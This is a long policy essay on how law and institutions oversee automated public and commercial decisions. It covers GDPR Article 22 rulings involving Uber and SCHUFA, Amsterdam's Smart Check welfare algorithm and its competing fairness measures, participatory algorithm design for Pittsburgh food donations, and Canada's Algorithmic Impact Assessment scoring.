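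The ruling also gave the three drivers a right to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. Uber replied that details of its fraud detection were trade secrets and would help people evade it. The Court of Appeal did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that in this and two related rulings, the court required information about the factors in a decision and their relative weight. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision.

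Uber did not provide it. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent only more details of the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already found to be symbolic, and nothing useful about the profiling.

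### Authority and competence to change the result

The court's language is close to the regulators' 2017 guidelines, which the EDPB later endorsed. Metikoš explains that under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati adds that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data. California's privacy regulator has since written its own test of human involvement.

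It is hard to say whether Nadia's officer would pass the European test. The officer is allowed to override the software and knows how to read a payroll record. But she had sixty files to clear, so she looked at three figures and approved the stop without the payslips that would have explained those figures. Her name is on the decision, and the city's records don't distinguish her approval from one that followed an hour of careful work.

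The number of overrides is a poor guide too. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer who catches seven of those mistakes will override 0.7% of decisions, while a colleague who approves everything will override none. An inspector who looked at 100 decisions by each would often find no overrides from either. To tell the reviewers apart, the inspector would need to know how long they spent on each file, what records they opened, whether they contacted anyone, and what they did in cases where the software was known to be wrong.

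### When a score is the decision

A company can also argue that its software makes no decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that banks and others use to judge whether someone will pay. Such a bureau can say that it only supplies a number and that the bank decides. The bank can point to an employee who approves or refuses each loan, but that employee may not know how the bureau calculated the score.

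On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out much of this argument by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or other company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Rijo notes that this put credit bureaus, as well as lenders, within Article 22. Having an employee at the end of the process no longer settles whether a decision is automated, because a court also has to ask how much the final decision depended on the score.

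If a separate company calculated the scores in Nadia's city, and officers stopped 98 of every 100 claims that scored 70 or more, Nadia could argue that the company made the decision when it gave her claim an 82. Her case would be weaker if officers rejected a third of the recommendations, as Allegheny's staff did with cases labelled mandatory. The phrase "draws strongly" does not specify a threshold between these two rates.

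Software can also do harm when nobody draws strongly on it. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders, the discriminatory system had little influence on any single choice but still changed which gender participants favoured overall. Article 22 is about how much a single decision depends on software, so it can easily miss an effect that appears only across many decisions.

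### How a reviewer takes a system outside the rule

Green objected that an agency can satisfy rules like Article 22 with a reviewer who approves everything. The Amsterdam ruling shows that European courts can reject such a reviewer as insufficient.

Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, of whom 100 are honest, and closes all their accounts automatically. Article 22 applies to each of these decisions. The platform then hires staff who read each file and have the power to change the result. They clear 20 of the honest drivers, who keep their accounts. The other 80 lose theirs under the same fraud rules as before, but because a person has now been meaningfully involved, they can no longer rely on Article 22's prohibition or on the safeguards that come with its exceptions.

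They may lose their right to an explanation as well. The Court of Appeal held that Article 15 requires companies to explain the logic of solely automated decisions only. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš argues that the GDPR's wording allows this view and hopes it will prevail.

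The SCHUFA ruling, which came a few months after Metikoš wrote, narrows the gap. If the platform's staff nearly always follow the software, the 80 drivers can argue that its fraud score was the real decision. Their case is harder to make if the staff use their own judgment fairly often and still miss most of the mistakes. The law then treats these drivers as already protected by a human decision-maker, although research on risk scores gives little reason to assume that a reviewer will notice a faulty rule.

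This gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer even where the money would do more good elsewhere. A platform that spent the same amount on correcting its fraud rules might clear 60 honest drivers instead of 20, but its decisions would still be solely automated, so it would still need an exception. The incentive is weaker if companies expect regulators to examine what their reviewers do. Regulators have so far been slow to do this. The French drivers complained in 2020 about a practice that began in 2018, and the fine came in 2026.

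### Recruitment in 2027

In November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would concern automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions that involve AI. Each year's action has one topic, and national authorities choose whether to join. The 2027 action will cover tools that screen job applicants, and the authorities will enforce both the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, which applicants can use to find out whether software rejected them.

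Recruitment will test what counts as human involvement. If 400 people apply for a job, software may rank them and a recruiter may carefully read the first 20 applications. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose whom to hire, but nobody read the other 380 applications, and the software's ranking was the only decision made about those applicants.

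## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and citizens' advice at the design stage

Article 22 concerns what a person does just before a decision takes effect. Amsterdam also asked people for advice much earlier, while it was still building Smart Check, software to screen welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to prove that a city could use such algorithms fairly, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

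### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted its Smart Check algorithm to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that officials cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

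Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable contributed to the score. The model did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid variables that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcode.

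The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the city's code and results, describes two weaknesses in this data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively. If staff had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could have learned that bias.

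No one lost a benefit because of a high score alone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city trained these employees to guard against automation bias and described their involvement as meaningful. If it was meaningful, Smart Check was outside Article 22. But being investigated is itself a harm, and only the first employee could prevent it.

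### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare, whether or not the city had asked. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform that uses the system's Dutch name, the developers gave the council a detailed presentation in late 2021. They explained the system's purpose, its data and variables, their analysis of bias, and how staff would work with it. Members asked questions and then deliberated on their own.

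Two more meetings did not persuade the council's members. Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that "everyone was against it". In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered treating a person's age as a sign of fraud discriminatory, and it objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data.

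At that rate, around 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which lead to debt too, and that caseworkers already screened every application by hand. But people on welfare are at least as well placed as data scientists to judge how much privacy to give up for 48 cases, because that is not a technical question.

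The developers responded to the advice by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias, and by taking more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They continued with the project, which the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system. The council withdrew from the project after six months.

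Removing variables dealt with only part of the council's objection. A model that does not use nationality can still treat nationalities differently if, for example, foreigners have on average registered at more addresses. The city found a strong bias of this kind in May 2022, when it tested the first model on recent applications. The council had already given its advice by then, so its members never had the chance to discuss the most important results.

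Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence. Its members heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Four measures of one bias

The first model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of all Dutch ones. A flag was wrong if staff saw nothing in the application that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports sets out four ways to judge whether these results are fair.

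| Measure | What it compares | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of flagged applicants | 33.33% | 39.60% |

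The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but to Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. Of the 346 flags on Dutch applicants, 137 (40%) were mistakes, compared with 177 of 530 (33%) for non-Dutch applicants.

The measures disagree because the two groups had different shares of applications that staff thought worth investigating. Calculated from the table, this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the share of applications with nothing to investigate, which was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. If the two groups had the same false positive share, their false positive rates would therefore differ. Only a model that never flagged anyone by mistake could satisfy all four measures.

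Suppose the city cleared 40 of the 177 wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and changed nothing else. The model would then wrongly flag 137 people in each group of 1,000, so the two groups would be treated equally as measured by the false positive share. But 28% of flagged non-Dutch applicants and 40% of flagged Dutch applicants would have been flagged by mistake, so the gap in the false discovery rate would almost double, from 6 points to 12.

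Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials reasoned that needless investigations hurt people and that every group should carry an equal part of that burden. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency. The choice is sensible, but someone like Nadia, who had declared her income correctly, might prefer the false positive rate, which measures the risk to people who have done nothing wrong. In the example where the city clears 40 people, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. An investigator might prefer the false discovery rate, because equalising it makes a flag equally strong evidence against anyone.

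Statisticians can calculate what each choice would do, but they have no special authority to decide who should bear the mistakes. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, listed in the bibliography of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, argues that people should settle such questions politically, by deliberation, because they involve a choice between competing values. The Participation Council could have done this, but city officials chose the measure themselves. The council's members knew what an investigation is like, and they could have compared the rows of the table without understanding the model. They might also have asked how far to trust the labels, since every measure except statistical parity would be distorted if caseworkers had been too ready to find fault with foreigners.

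### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the May 2022 test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

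The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among those who had not needed it, they gave more weight to non-Western applicants and less to Western ones. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and characteristics that were common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

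However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag by mistake. The city had not checked the results for parents. Van der Vliet had helped found the group Women on Welfare, so the council might well have asked about mothers if it had still been involved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair results for migrant women.

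The city then piloted the reweighted model on real applications, from April to August 2023 according to the city, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the evaluators could not tell whether it discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that the city carried out more investigations during the pilot and was barely more likely to find a problem in each one. For example, if the city investigates 150 people instead of 100, and half of them have done nothing wrong in either case, needless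 investigations rise from 50 to 75. If both accounts use the same measure of false positives, they cannot both be correct.

Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case because it published the figures behind its analysis, but its evidence has gaps. For privacy reasons, the city ran the tests itself and shared only totals, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody knows what caseworkers would have done with the same applications. The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low, since the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases needed investigating. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

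In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city give up Smart Check. He argued that it would always risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council reviewed the pilot in early 2024 and agreed with him on 17 April. (The city's account dates the council's first discussion to February 2023, which must be a mistake because the pilot had not yet begun.) The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

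Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizens with a crucial role in the project and notes that city councillors eventually had much the same concerns as the Participation Council. The Participation Council's members had predicted the problem, but Groot Wassink stopped the project 20 months after they advised doing so, based on a pilot they had opposed, so their advice probably had little to do with his decision. The clearest effect of their advice was on the list of variables.

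The decision also returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city knew to be biased. Van der Vliet was not surprised, and said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. By mid-2025, the city had several times postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' bias, and had abolished the Participation Council.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, gave participants much more control. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whoever was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to spread the food more fairly. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so keeping food nearby means shorter drives for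 volunteers but less food for poorer neighbourhoods.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing the algorithm with 23 donors, volunteers, employees of the charity and staff of recipient organisations. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the weeks since the last donation. The researchers used each participant's choices to calculate a weight for each factor. This gave them a simple model of the participant's views, which scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Ten of them preferred the model learned from their choices, and the other five preferred their own rules.

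For each donation, every model then ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a voting method called the Borda rule. With three recipients, each model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its third gets none. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a youth club third, and another ranks the club first, the pantry second and the shelter third. The last model ranks the pantry first, the shelter second and the club third. The pantry wins with four points, ahead of the shelter with three and the club with two, because every model ranks it first or second.

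Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three employees shared the 46% and eight recipient organisations shared the 24%, so each employee had about five times as much influence as each recipient organisation. Participants thought this was right because employees knew the whole operation. The software showed its top 12 recipients to a dispatcher, who made the final choice, so a person still reviewed each decision.

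Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same amount and 100 if one receives everything. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations under the algorithm, compared with 5% under the dispatchers. The algorithm also sent more food to poor areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

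The researchers compared the algorithm with hurried dispatchers, not with an algorithm that experts had designed alone, so these results do not show that participation made the algorithm better. Choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. Almost any systematic method might have improved on the dispatchers' habits. The test accounted for opening hours and types of food, but could not show whether an organisation would have accepted a donation or a volunteer would have driven it there.

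The study gives better evidence about what people learned. None of the participants had a programming background, yet they built models that they felt represented their views, and they considered the joint algorithm fair. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives but began to doubt this after seeing their models. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food.

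The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these people knew little about how the charity worked, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. In Amsterdam, by contrast, people on welfare took part but had no power to decide. All but one of the Pittsburgh participants were white, and they joined after the charity had decided it wanted an algorithm. They could choose how the algorithm would weigh distance against need, but the study could not show what the charity would have done if they had asked it to stop the project.

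Some of their choices did not carry over when the charity's software platform later worked with Lee on a tool that suggests recipients to dispatchers in several cities. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a tool that removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are close or have not received anything for a while. The description does not mention stakeholders' votes. The designers also left out figures on food insecurity by area because some cities lack them, even though the Pittsburgh participants had wanted more food to go to poorer areas with little access to it.

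Volunteers now have a different kind of influence, through feedback. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language model that sorts volunteers' comments, suggests which donors and recipients the charity should follow up with, and updates the directions it gives to drivers. In tests, the model found 96% of the problems volunteers had reported, and 71% of the comments it flagged did describe a problem. It also revealed that 0.5% of donors caused more than 30% of the problems. The model helps organisers notice recurring problems, but the organisers decide how to respond.

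### Consultation without control

Critics of participatory design have described problems similar to those in both cities. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", or using people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They argue that good participation depends on its local context, while the technology industry wants to build one product for everyone. The food charity faced this conflict when its tool spread to other cities. Sloane and colleagues also want organisations to recognise participation as work. Lee and her colleagues paid participants $10 an hour.

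Sherry Arnstein's ladder, a common way to describe how much power participants have, ranks forms of participation from token consultation up to real control. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between asking people for views that designers then interpret and building people's choices directly into the algorithm. Smart Check's developers took the first approach. They explained the system in detail and changed it in response to advice, so it would be unfair to call the consultation a sham. But they acted on the advice that let the project continue and set aside the advice to end it. Ofqual's advisory group on exam grades similarly lacked power.

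People with little power can still refuse to take part. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane and colleagues, points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. The Participation Council's withdrawal in 2022 made it harder for the city to claim that welfare recipients supported Smart Check. But the council also lost its chance to influence the fairness measure and the reweighting, which is a disadvantage of refusing when the project goes ahead anyway.

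Delgado and colleagues found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that projects described as participatory differ widely and share no set of principles. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 such projects around the world. Participants helped define the problem in 85 and took part in governance in 72, but were involved in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9. Developers make some of the most important choices at those two stages, such as the Amsterdam team's decision about which groups to reweight.

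Of the 131 projects, 6 count as public consultation and 39 are led by communities. These counts don't show how common consultation or community control is in general, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Exercises that changed nothing would often have been left out. He also searched mainly in English and German, and more than half of the projects come from the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya.

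Other researchers are looking for ways to involve people before a system does harm. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, argue that officials and companies usually govern new technology from the top down and react only after something goes wrong, which leaves marginalised communities with little power until then. This is the same Green who criticised human oversight policies. The three ran workshops in Detroit where people from the city's food sovereignty movement, which seeks local control over food, tried to anticipate how technology might affect them. Saxena, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, also want the public to take part when an agency first considers an algorithm and decides whether to adopt it, and think this will require new methods.

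Amsterdam has since written guidelines for involving citizens in its AI projects. Officials should explain from the start what participants can influence and what the city will do with their advice. The city can still decide against the advice, but officials must explain why. In 2024 the city also set up a citizen panel for software that recognises objects in images of its streets, and involved the panel throughout research and development.

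## Canada's impact assessment before an automated system is used

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely effects before they use it on real people, whereas Amsterdam's officials decided for themselves whom to consult about Smart Check and when. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and has applied it to new systems since April 2020. A department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes its answers. The resulting score determines whether outside experts must examine the system, what the department must tell people about it, and whether a human must make the final decision.

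### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that make or support a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, if the institution developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020 or has significantly changed it since then. Supporting a decision includes producing a risk score, summarizing a client's file, or suggesting a course of action to an officer through a chatbot. The directive also covers pilots whose results affect real clients, as Smart Check's did.

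The Canadian directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved. If Nadia's city were a Canadian federal department, it would have to assess its payroll software no matter how carefully its officers checked the results.

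The directive has some large exclusions. It does not cover national security systems, and the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well as collecting taxes, falls outside it because of the agency's founding law. Departments also need not assess software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, although simple rules can cause systemic errors. For example, if regulations counted wages in the month they arrived, a department could automate that rule without an assessment and cut the benefits of everyone whose employer paid late.

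The government enforces the directive on itself through the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that can impose consequences on a department that ignores it. But Mabkhout notes in *Directive* that such instruments guide officials' discretion without being truly legally binding.

### How the answers become an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* and last modified in May 2026. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Almost two thirds of those points come from questions about the system's data and its impact on people. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risks.

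A department should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when it can still change its plans, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The department publishes the second version, then reviews it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. Systems that score up to 25% are at Level I (little or no impact), those from 26% to 50% are at Level II (moderate), those from 51% to 75% are at Level III (high), and those above 75% are at Level IV (very high).

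The deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it at Level II. The table shows the main requirements at each level in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
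|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice before decisions | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
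| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision. The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, proposed giving notice at Level I as well and making recourse "timely, effective, and easy to access". It also proposed that departments record complaints and overrides and use them to correct the system, much as the EDPS recommends to EU institutions.

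The directive relies most on human reviewers where the stakes are highest. If Green is right that reviewers often fail to correct an algorithm, having a human make the final decision is a weak safeguard for a Level IV system, and the peer review and the Treasury Board's approval matter more.

The scoring also has two weaknesses. A department can earn the 15% deduction without consulting anyone, because questions about consultation account for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the other 67 are 87% of the total. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is strict for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but too lenient for risk questions, because a department that has never looked into a danger can get the same score as one that has investigated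 it and found nothing.

### Scoring an employment-insurance tool

Canada's employment insurance programme recalculates a claim when new information arrives, such as a corrected record of someone's earnings. Since 2013 this has produced about 300,000 recalculations a year, and a backlog. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. The department planned to close the claims marked "no change" so that officers could work on the others.

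An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which used an earlier questionnaire with 51 risk questions, gives the maximum score for each part.

| Part of the questionnaire | Points scored | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 44 |
| Raw impact score | 30 | 126 |

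Most of the points were for the use of data. The department scored four points for using personal information, four for combining several sources and four for connecting the model to other computer systems. Under impact, it scored two points for partial automation and one point for each of seven answers that described the effects as reversible, brief or negligible.

The model earned 29 of the 46 mitigation points, or 63%. It needed 37 for a deduction from its risk score, which therefore stayed at 30 out of 126, or 24%. That put the model at Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review, notify claimants or have a human make the final decision. Three more risk points would have raised the score to 26% and put the model at Level II.

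Some of the department's answers are disputable. It stated that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many people on employment insurance have just lost their jobs. It expected little or no impact on their economic interests, explaining that the model identified claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". It acknowledged that, in the worst case, the model would mark a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more. If one in ten of the claims marked "no change" needed a change, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. The department did not explain whether the 90% referred to the share of "no change" claims that were marked correctly, so the true number could be higher or lower.

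As safeguards, the department planned to have staff check a random sample of the "no change" claims and to have an officer recalculate any claim if the claimant inquired about it. But at Level I the department did not have to announce that it was using software, and a claimant who does not know that software closed the recalculation may not think to inquire.

The written explanations give little detail. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including those on people's rights and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It consulted its own legal, privacy and policy staff, among others, but no one outside the federal government. It had not analysed how the data might affect men, women and other groups differently.

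### A newer assessment for study permits

The immigration department used a newer questionnaire for a tool that handles foreign students' applications to extend their study permits. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes the assessment, which the department published in November 2025. The tool uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to identify routine applications and mark them as eligible. It cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Officers handle the other applications, check every applicant for security and criminality, and make all final decisions.

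The department scored 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points. On the current scale, 69 is 90% of the 77 available mitigation points, so the 15% deduction applies and lowers the risk score to 49.3, or 29% of the maximum. That score falls in Level II, as it would have without the deduction.

The permit tool thus ranks above the employment-insurance model, even though an officer sees every student's application and apparently nobody looks at most of the recalculations the insurance department closes. Part of the difference may come from the newer questionnaire, which has more questions about impacts and data. The immigration department also gave franker answers. It acknowledged that the public watches immigration closely, that eligibility requires judgment, and that an error could affect many people because the tool processes every extension application from within Canada.

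Its consultation was also broader, but still did not include the people affected. The department consulted the foreign ministry (Global Affairs Canada) and the unions that represent visa officers. Neither represents students, who were waiting an average of 162 days for an extension. Students might have asked how much longer people would wait if the tool could not approve their applications.

### What is known about compliance

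The number of systems that lack a required assessment is hard to determine. In November 2025, the government published a register of its AI systems, compiled from the assessments and from replies to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The use of these other sources suggests that the assessments do not cover all federal AI. However, the register does not give a compliance rate, because many AI systems play no part in decisions about people and many systems that the directive covers do not use AI.

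Late assessments are just as hard to detect, because entries on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* show when a department released an assessment but not when it began to use the system. For example, the immigration department released its assessment of facial recognition for passports in August 2025, and the summary describes the technology in the present tense. The assessment may have been late, or the system may predate the directive and have needed an assessment only after a significant change. Departments sometimes return to their assessments. The department responsible for a tool that screens work permits for graduates modified the tool's September 2023 entry 14 months later.

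Departments do not publish the early version of each assessment, which matters most for the design, so outsiders cannot see whether a department completed it on time or changed anything because of it. The employment-insurance assessment records no change to the model in response to its findings. The immigration department's permit tool builds on an automation project that the department had discontinued, for reasons that Immigration News Canada does not give. There is no clear case of an assessment stopping a Canadian system. The public would probably not know of one, because a department that abandons a project before launch has no final assessment to publish.

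Peer review is the main outside check on a department's answers. It applies from Level II upwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The reviewers may come from a university, a non-governmental organisation or another part of the government. For Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada examined both the model and the department's assessment. Such reviewers can find a flaw in the code or a doubtful score, but they are unlikely to know how waiting for a permit affects applicants.

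### Europe's two assessment duties

European law gives organisations more reason to ask those people, but does not firmly require it. Article 35 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation has to describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. The duty applies to private companies like Uber as well as to cities.

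The organisation must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate", and may limit this to protect commercial or public interests. It decides this itself, and need not publish the assessment. But if the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. The Canadian directive gives no outside body that power over departments.

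Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and from companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must identify the groups likely to be affected, how those groups could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a supervisory authority of the results. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants doesn't have to do this assessment, although it will usually need a data protection assessment.

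Article 27 does not require organisations to consult the people affected, though the Act's non-binding preamble suggests that they could involve those people's representatives. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Margot Kaminski, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, trace a growing number of American and European provisions that give affected groups a part in governing AI. They argue that AI systems harm neighbourhoods and communities as well as individuals, and that the law should give these groups rights, including a collective right to contest a system. With such a right, Amsterdam's Participation Council could have challenged Smart Check without waiting for someone to appeal against an investigation.

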